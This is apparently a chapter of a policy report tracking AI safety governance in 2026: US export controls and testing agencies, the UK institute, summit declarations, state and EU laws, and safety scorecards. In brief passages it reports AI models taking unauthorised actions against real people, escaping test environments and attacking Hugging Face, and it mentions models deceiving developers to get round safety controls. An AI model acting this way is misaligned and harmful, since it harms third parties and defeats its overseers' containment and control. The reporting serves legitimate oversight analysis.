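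The department first restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of government-approved organisations, then lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). In return, Anthropic agreed to steps meant to limit misuse of the model's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warning that he could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. It also reports that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 under federal pressure.

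In one respect this was the strongest action any government had taken in support of the promise to stop. Officials treated a weak safeguard as a reason to withdraw a finished model, at real cost to an American company. But the directive was aimed at foreign users, and its terms meant Anthropic could have kept serving Americans without fixing the flaw. This suggests that officials were more concerned about rival states than about safety in general.

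The way officials reached the decision also makes it a poor precedent. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the ban, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over. No one published a threshold that Fable 5 had crossed, so other developers could not learn what would get their own models suspended.

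Hostility to Anthropic may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, although OpenAI never had to withdraw a model already on sale.

### The White House Accord

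After the summer's hacking incidents, the administration returned to voluntary promises. In the White House Accord of September 2026, the leading companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to keep those systems from hacking others "in unintended ways" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The public can read the accord, which Trump posted, but not the August framework. Trump called the approach "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

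The auditing promise supports the norm of external testing but gives the government no part in the audits. A few days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its stated task is to keep the United States ahead in the technology. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", so the Accord is weaker evidence that he shares the companies' stated concerns.

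### What the federal testers publish

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the centre would keep evaluating models internally. Five months later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings, while others thought closer contact with the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

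"Stopped publishing" is slightly too strong. The table shows the main evaluations of named models that the institute has published since 2024.

| Year | Model evaluated | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both jointly with the UK institute | United States |
| 2025 | DeepSeek models; Kimi K2 Thinking (tested in November) | China |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 (jointly with the UK institute) | China |

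At least two of the 2026 evaluations followed the June instruction. By mid-November, NIST's news page also listed a set of practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, issued under the centre's new name.

The number of reports barely changed, but the 2024 reports described American models that the institutes had tested before release, while the later ones describe Chinese models. This shift began in 2025, well before anyone ordered a halt, so an assessor who dated the loss of public information to June 2026 would be at least a year too late.

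Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the difference. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off for the test, and the assessment does not report how well those safeguards work.

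Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to examine whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna's letter of 13 August 2026 cites reporting that CAISI had dropped such material from its latest evaluations.

Members of both parties objected to the halt. In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd accepted that the NSA should assess cyber threats but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). His objection carries particular weight because he belongs to the president's party. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also asked policymakers to strengthen it. The expectation of public government testing therefore still has supporters, but by November they had not persuaded the administration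 to resume regular reports.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute also changed its name, becoming the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. It has also drawn closer to the intelligence services, and Transformer reports that its interim director is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Judging by names and personnel alone, Britain and the United States seem to have made the same change.

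Their published work has diverged, though. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. In August 2026 AISI also disclosed an embarrassing failure in its own testing. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber evaluations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. It published the count and said it did not fully understand why the models had left the test environment.

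Funding explains part of the difference. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times that. The two CAISI figures are compatible because the higher one includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, roughly what Britain already spends on AISI.

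A larger budget alone would not have let the American testers publish. AISI, despite its budget, has no direct regulatory authority and could not compel a company to let it test a model. The British government has not introduced the bill on powerful models that it promised in 2024.

### Four summits

The international declarations are easier to compare than national policies, because each is a short text with a list of supporters.

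| Summit | What governments said about safety | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier developers have a particular responsibility for safety, including through testing | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU; not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Safe and trustworthy AI was one aim among several; the text noted earlier voluntary commitments | About 60 countries, including China; not the United States or Britain |
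| Delhi, February 2026 | Secure and trusted AI was one of seven themes, with an emphasis on voluntary measures | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

Support for the summit statements widened as their safety content shrank. Seoul came closest to a specific commitment that a developer could break, because companies there promised to stop if risks exceeded their thresholds. By Delhi, the text required so little of developers that governments with opposite views on regulation could all sign it. The number of signatures is therefore a misleading measure of international support, since it would put the peak at Delhi.

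The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, and the United States refused partly because it disliked the direction of the talks. The British government complained that the declaration did too little on global governance and national security, so it would be a mistake to count its refusal as a rejection of safety.

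Governments' technical work has lasted better than their declarations. The network of national AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in 2024 has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, but it still publishes guidance on how to test models.

### Abandoned, or recast as national security

This record could mean that governments, led by the United States, have dropped the safety norm. The repeal of the 2023 order, the removal of "safety" from several names and Trump's remarks about a hoax all support that reading. The record could also mean that governments kept testing but recast it as a matter of national security and told the public less. The table shows these two effects separately for the American decisions.

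| Step | Effect on outside testing | Effect on public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 order, January 2025 | Agreements with two companies continued | Little direct change, since reports had gone to officials |
| New agreements, May 2026 | Wider: five companies | Narrower: the department removed the description |
| Order and framework, June to August 2026 | Wider for cyber risks, but voluntary | Narrower: classified benchmarks, unpublished framework |
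| Halt to CAISI's reports, June 2026 | Internal testing continued | Narrower, with exceptions for Chinese models |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Test results had little influence | No detailed public reasons |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies promised independent auditors | Public text, but no published plan for monitoring |

The second reading fits better. An administration that had stopped caring about dangerous capabilities would have had no reason to sign three more testing agreements or to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5, a step that officials justified by citing a danger. But the range of dangers officials accept as reasons for testing has narrowed mostly to hacking, and they reserve the right to decide case by case.

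National security does not require this much secrecy. Britain also adopted the national security label and brought in people from its intelligence services, but it kept publishing, even about its own mistakes. Not publishing is therefore a separate policy choice by the United States, and a later administration could reverse it and still run classified tests.

Keeping test results secret still does damage while it lasts. A secret test can protect the public if officials act on the results, but outsiders can't tell whether they did, and the one visible case suggests that the testers had little say. An assessor should score the US government's conduct as moderate on testing before release and low on publishing results. If the government published an evaluation of a new American model and explained what officials did about the findings, that would be good reason to raise the score for publishing.

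## Laws that require testing or disclosure

While the US federal government relied on voluntary agreements, the European Union and three American states wrote parts of the 2023 and 2024 promises into law. These laws are the strongest evidence that norms are not simply weakening, because a company can abandon a promise on its own but needs a legislature to repeal a law. However, the state laws mostly require developers to follow rules they write themselves, so how much these laws require still depends on what developers choose to promise.

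### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four laws that directly requires developers to test their models. Its strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025.

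The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety and security framework and, as Zhu notes, send each update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. They also agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise to stop, except that a regulator reads the documents. The developer still proposes the criteria for acceptable risk. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

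California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, these large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) describes such risks as those that could cause at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 injuries or deaths. When large developers release a new model, they must also publish the results of the risk assessments done under their framework. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or which results are too dangerous.

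SB 53 does more to strengthen norms on internal deployment, which had hardly been written down in 2023. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, although they can propose a different reasonable schedule (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The public doesn't automatically see these summaries.

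New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers reports that developers must register with the state by then, and that a new office will oversee them. A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review developers' frameworks. If the centre gets good access to the models, New York could check more than its law requires.

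Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first law in any American state to require large developers to pay for an independent audit of their safety practices every year. They must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the starting dates, which are later than some news reports suggest. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk begins in January 2027, but the audits and most other duties begin a year later.

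| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for false statements; 1 January 2028 for most duties |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the fullest duties | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the fullest duties |
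| Testing | Required by the Act | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides |
| Safety framework | Code signatories follow it and send it to the AI Office | Publish and follow | Publish | Publish, with audits of compliance |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
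| Independent audit | No annual audit; Code signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties sought by the attorney general |
| Forbids release of an unsafe model | Not automatically, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | No | No | No |

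Only the European rules give a regulator a clear way to keep an unsafe model off the market. In California, releasing a dangerous model could break the law only if the developer's own framework said it would withhold that model.

California nearly had a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and made developers' legal liability clearer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls SB 53 a compromise that replaced regulatory control with transparency. As these two bills show, a norm can become law because legislators have removed its most demanding part.

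### Publishing rules and meeting a standard

A law like SB 53 holds each developer to its own rules, whereas an outside standard would treat developers with equally dangerous models the same. For example, one developer might promise not to release a model that raises novices' success at a specified biological task by more than 10 percentage points, while another promises to take "appropriate action" if it considers a risk unacceptable. If both then test models that raise success by 12 points, the first has to hold back its model or risk a penalty, but the second can release its model and say that it followed its framework.

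The more precise developer therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives both developers a reason to write vaguely. An Illinois-style audit wouldn't remove this incentive, because the auditor would check each developer's compliance with its own framework. The first developer could also loosen its threshold before releasing the model. In California, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval.

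Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that SB 53 amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

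It is less certain that the law has already made frameworks vaguer. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty after SB 53 took effect, but Google DeepMind had already removed a number from one of its thresholds before then, and companies have other reasons to avoid precise promises. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that only just passes the revenue threshold and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies would have a stronger incentive to write vaguely if a state raised its penalties without also requiring more detailed frameworks.

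Supporters of disclosure laws think an outside standard would be worse for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up, so regulation should start with mandatory transparency. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour and that the reports should help legislators write better rules later. These arguments are a good reason not to put one particular biology test into a statute, but a weaker reason to let developers avoid naming any test or threshold, since the state could require them to specify their own.

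California requires a developer to justify changes to its framework but not to list them all. Zhu suggests a similarly modest fix: requiring a full list or a redline. This would let outsiders see what the company had dropped without giving officials control over the content.

### What regulators have done so far

The Midas Project's complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of SB 53. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it appears not to have announced any finding or penalty over the complaint by late November 2026. The lack of an announcement doesn't clear OpenAI, because prosecutors often investigate in private, but it leaves open whether a developer can rely on its own reading of an ambiguous framework.

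The July attack on Hugging Face by about 700 AI agents exposed a different gap. It fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, which legislators wrote with catastrophic AI risks in mind, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls, so some escapes could be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

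Officials turned to older laws instead. On 4 August, several state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, then sued it on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

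The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. But courts can count violations in other ways, and the court orders California wants could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties.

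In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Other developers have disclosed escapes too, so the complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, but it doesn't justify OpenAI's own testing. No court has ruled on the claims. Even a win for California would mainly support a duty to contain models safely during testing, so it shouldn't count as enforcement of the norm that developers publish their results.

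*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published six days before the suit, assesses what SB 53 still needs. Singer and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose what they find, and government checks their claims. In its first year, the law has worked better for disclosure than for checking. Singer and colleagues say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say it is still important to get some basic choices right, including which companies the rules should cover and how much detail a framework should contain.

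The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a critical first step, and some of its contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the law. One writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and its criticisms match the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

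The European record is even shorter because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A lack of penalties by November would therefore be weak evidence that it is unwilling to impose them.

### Delays and federal attempts to override the states

Not every legal change has made the rules stricter. An EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties will now apply from December 2027 for some systems, a delay of 16 months, and from August 2028 for others, a delay of a year. These duties cover how organisations use AI in sensitive decisions and are separate from the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so the delay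 is not evidence of weaker rules on testing frontier models.

The American efforts to override state laws are a more direct threat, because they could remove duties that already apply to frontier developers. There have been several:

- Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which failed in July 2025.
- In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission began an inquiry that suggested it might use its own powers to override these laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, as California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) records.
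- That November, supporters of a federal override tried to put one into the annual defence bill.
- President Trump also signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

These efforts have not stopped the states so far. Illinois passed its law the following year, with a unanimous vote in its House. Members of both parties also opposed the override in the defence bill. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, from the California Attorney General's Office, lists 36 attorneys general who signed a letter against it, including those of Utah, Tennessee and South Carolina. By Simmons and Jo's measure, that variety is a sign of strength. But the signatories were defending states' right to regulate AI, and many were thinking of harm to children,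 so their letter is weaker evidence that they all support testing frontier models.

### Bills that have not become law

The most demanding federal proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. It would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The voluntary review in Trump's June order covers a narrower range of dangers.

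Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. That would give the United States something close to a ban on releasing unsafe models, which none of the three state laws contains. But the bill would allow deployment if the government missed its deadline, so developers could deploy models before an understaffed agency had finished reviewing them. In late November the bill was before two House committees.

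Two other federal proposals were at an earlier stage. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The bill would set a federal floor for AI rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. A floor normally lets states impose stricter rules, which the earlier federal efforts would have blocked. Three other House members previewed a SAFE AI Act the same day. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, none of the bipartisan proposals in Congress had become law.

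California may be the first to move from requiring companies to publish rules towards requiring them to meet a standard. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations from four experts. Under these, the state would set baseline requirements for every covered company and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI, and order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

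According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts recommend that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers who give them work. The experts also recommend shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring reports of more kinds of incident. Legislators can introduce bills based on these recommendations from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them from January.

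Newsom signed two related bills that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, and in September he ordered agencies to speed up both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that centre on published safety frameworks.

In September 2024 the Australian government consulted on proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and general-purpose models, including testing before deployment. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

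### Replacing a norm or crowding it out

A law can replace a voluntary norm by requiring developers to keep doing what they promised. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that officials can enforce. Some developers welcomed this. Anthropic said the law made official what many companies already did and made competition fairer by making disclosure compulsory. Companies that worry about careless rivals have good reason to prefer a law to a promise, since rivals can't legally ignore a law to gain an advantage.

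OpenAI's behaviour also supports the replacement argument. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the company endorsed the Illinois bill and published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on the day the state's House passed it. OpenAI designed the framework to match the requirements of all three states, one of which had not yet enacted its law. The company had opposed an earlier version of California's law, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked the state to make SB 53 tougher. It may want a tougher law partly to bind its competitors, but that would still extend the duty to developers who had never accepted it.

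The crowding-out argument is that once a law sets a minimum, developers stop feeling obliged to do more. The timing of Anthropic's retreat is weak evidence for this. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law required the company to justify the change but not to keep the pledge. However, Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and OpenAI had already tied its safeguards to rivals' behaviour in April 2025, before California passed the law.

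Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents, which could make it easier for the legal ones to crowd out the voluntary ones. If courts and regulators look only at the compliance documents, companies could weaken the promises in their other policies while still meeting every legal duty. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework repeats California's rule on justifying changes almost word for word, which suggests that lawyers wrote at least part of it to satisfy the statute.

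Legal liability may also change how developers respond to criticism. Before 2026, a company that admitted breaking its framework risked mainly embarrassment. In California, that admission could now help a prosecutor, so a company has more reason to say its wording was ambiguous, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. If apologies become rarer after 2026, an assessor using the ladder of responses should not assume that developers care less about the norm, because they may only be taking legal advice.

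The best way to separate the two effects is to watch practices that the law leaves optional. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside testers, but it doesn't require them to give testers employee-like access. Anthropic began giving METR that access in October 2026, more than nine months after the law took effect, which is evidence against a general crowding-out effect. The pause pledge is evidence for one. Smaller developers offer another comparison, because the law's fullest duties don't apply to a company below the revenue threshold that still publishes detailed test results.

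## What published scorecards show and how to read them

Several organisations grade AI developers on safety or transparency, and news reports often treat the grades as evidence that norms are strengthening or weakening. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took one scorecard as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode. Scorecards can save an assessor months of collecting documents. But each one converts evidence into numbers differently, and most change between editions, so a developer's score can fall even if its behaviour has not changed.

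### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and covered by Axios, assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best.

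Each letter grade has a value on the American university scale. An A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0; a plus adds about 0.3 and a minus subtracts about 0.3. If four reviewers give a company B, B−, C+ and C for governance, its governance score is the average of 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, which is 2.5, or a C+. The company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

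The four indicators on existential safety therefore count for as much as the ten on information sharing. Within a domain, each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute doesn't publish grades for single indicators. A company's published grade for risk assessment, for example, combines external testing with five other indicators.

### Winter 2025 to Summer 2026

Eight companies appear in both the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and the previous edition, from Winter 2025.

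| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |

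Of the eight companies' letter grades, one rose, four fell and three stayed the same. Seven companies' scores fell and only Meta's rose. The average score for the eight dropped from 1.56 to 1.39.

Letter grades are a poor guide to how much a score changed. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped 0.03 points, to just below the 2.3 required for a C+, though one passage of the Summer report still gives it a C+. Alibaba's score fell more than three times as much, but its grade stayed at D−.

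xAI and DeepSeek account for about 70 per cent of all the points lost. The three leading companies lost 0.11 points between them, which is too little to support any claim about their conduct.

The trend looks quite different over a longer period. In the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76 and Meta 1.06. All four scored higher a year later, as did DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Of the seven companies in both summer editions, only xAI scored lower. The average for those seven rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47. An assessor could therefore correctly report either that most companies declined over the latest interval or that most improved over the year.

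Grades since the first edition, from December 2024, give little support to a claim of steady decline. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* lists that edition's grades as C for Anthropic, D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D− for xAI and F for Meta. By Summer 2026, all of these companies except xAI had a better grade.

DeepSeek's scores over the three latest editions were 0.37, 1.02 and 0.47. It seems more likely that the panel's judgement or the available evidence changed than that the company improved its safety practices that much in a few months and then abandoned them. The fall in the latest edition may partly reflect an unusually generous score in the one before.

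### What else changed between the editions

The institute kept the 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Both belong to the current harms domain, so if they had caused the decline, grades there should have fallen most. They didn't. The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) can be compared with the later ones:

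| Domain | Companies up | Companies down | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Current harms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The new indicators may explain some individual results. For example, Meta fell from D+ to D− for current harms, and a reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. But most of the decline came from three domains where the number of indicators stayed the same.

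The panel also shrank from eight reviewers to seven, as two left and one joined. If five people graded each domain, and a newcomer marked every company a full grade lower than the reviewer they replaced, each domain score and the overall score would fall by 0.2. That could easily account for the falls at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and most of the fall at Z.ai. It couldn't by itself account for the falls of more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek, and a reviewer who was harsher on everyone wouldn't explain Meta's rise.

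The survey may explain part of the change in Meta's and xAI's scores. Meta answered it for the Summer edition but not the Winter one, and xAI answered only for Winter. Answering is one of the information-sharing indicators, and the answers provide evidence on external testing and whistleblower protection. Meta's rise might therefore partly reflect better disclosure of what it was already doing. Changes in who answered don't explain the declines at Z.ai, which answered both times, or DeepSeek, which answered neither time and fell the most.

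Mistral, the new company, scored lowest, at 0.33. Reviewers are supposed to grade against absolute standards, so adding Mistral shouldn't affect the other companies' grades, but it does lower the industry average. The average for all nine companies was 1.27, down 0.28 points from the Winter average of 1.56, and about 0.12 points of that fall came only from adding Mistral.

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the latest grades on 3 June 2026, so they do not reflect the Hugging Face attack, the pauses that followed or the arrival of embedded evaluators.

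### Reading one indicator instead of the total

The overall grade for safety frameworks can hide the most important change, and it would badly mislead someone tracking pledges to pause. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B− in the same period that it dropped its pause pledge, although one reviewer thought that retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework, including definitions, thresholds and outside review of its risk reports.

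The useful evidence on external testing before release is in the appendix's grading sheets. They show that four of the nine companies had named outside testers for the model the institute examined.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Access | Payment and publication | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, the US and UK institutes and others | Up to three weeks; a version without safety training | Payment offered to all, though some decline; OpenAI must approve findings from before release | Finished after broad internal use |
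| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Up to three weeks; safety filters off | Testers paid; Google has the final say on what its model card contains | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | A version without safety training | Not stated | Finished before broad internal use |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | Pre-release versions, including full reasoning | Testers may publish after company review | Not stated |

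Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned any such testing. The institute found no public mention of such testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI's model card did not specify any. In the release log, an assessor should record a definite "no" only for Z.ai and a dash for the other four.

The risk assessment grades do not show these differences. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all received a C+, although OpenAI named at least five outside testers and Anthropic named one. Meta received a D+, yet it was the only company to report that outside tests were complete before broad internal use. Meta's reported conduct was therefore better than OpenAI's on the norm of testing before internal deployment. The report's summary omits this and states that only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use.

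The scorecards are only as reliable as the companies' statements. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and measures how much developers disclose. It scores companies out of 100 on indicators that cover the whole supply chain, from training data and computing power to a model's effects on the economy. Notes for each indicator define what a company must disclose to earn credit. The researchers send companies their scores or work with them on their disclosures before publication.

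The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The method changed in both 2024 and 2025, so the apparent sharp gain and almost complete reversal may partly reflect those changes.

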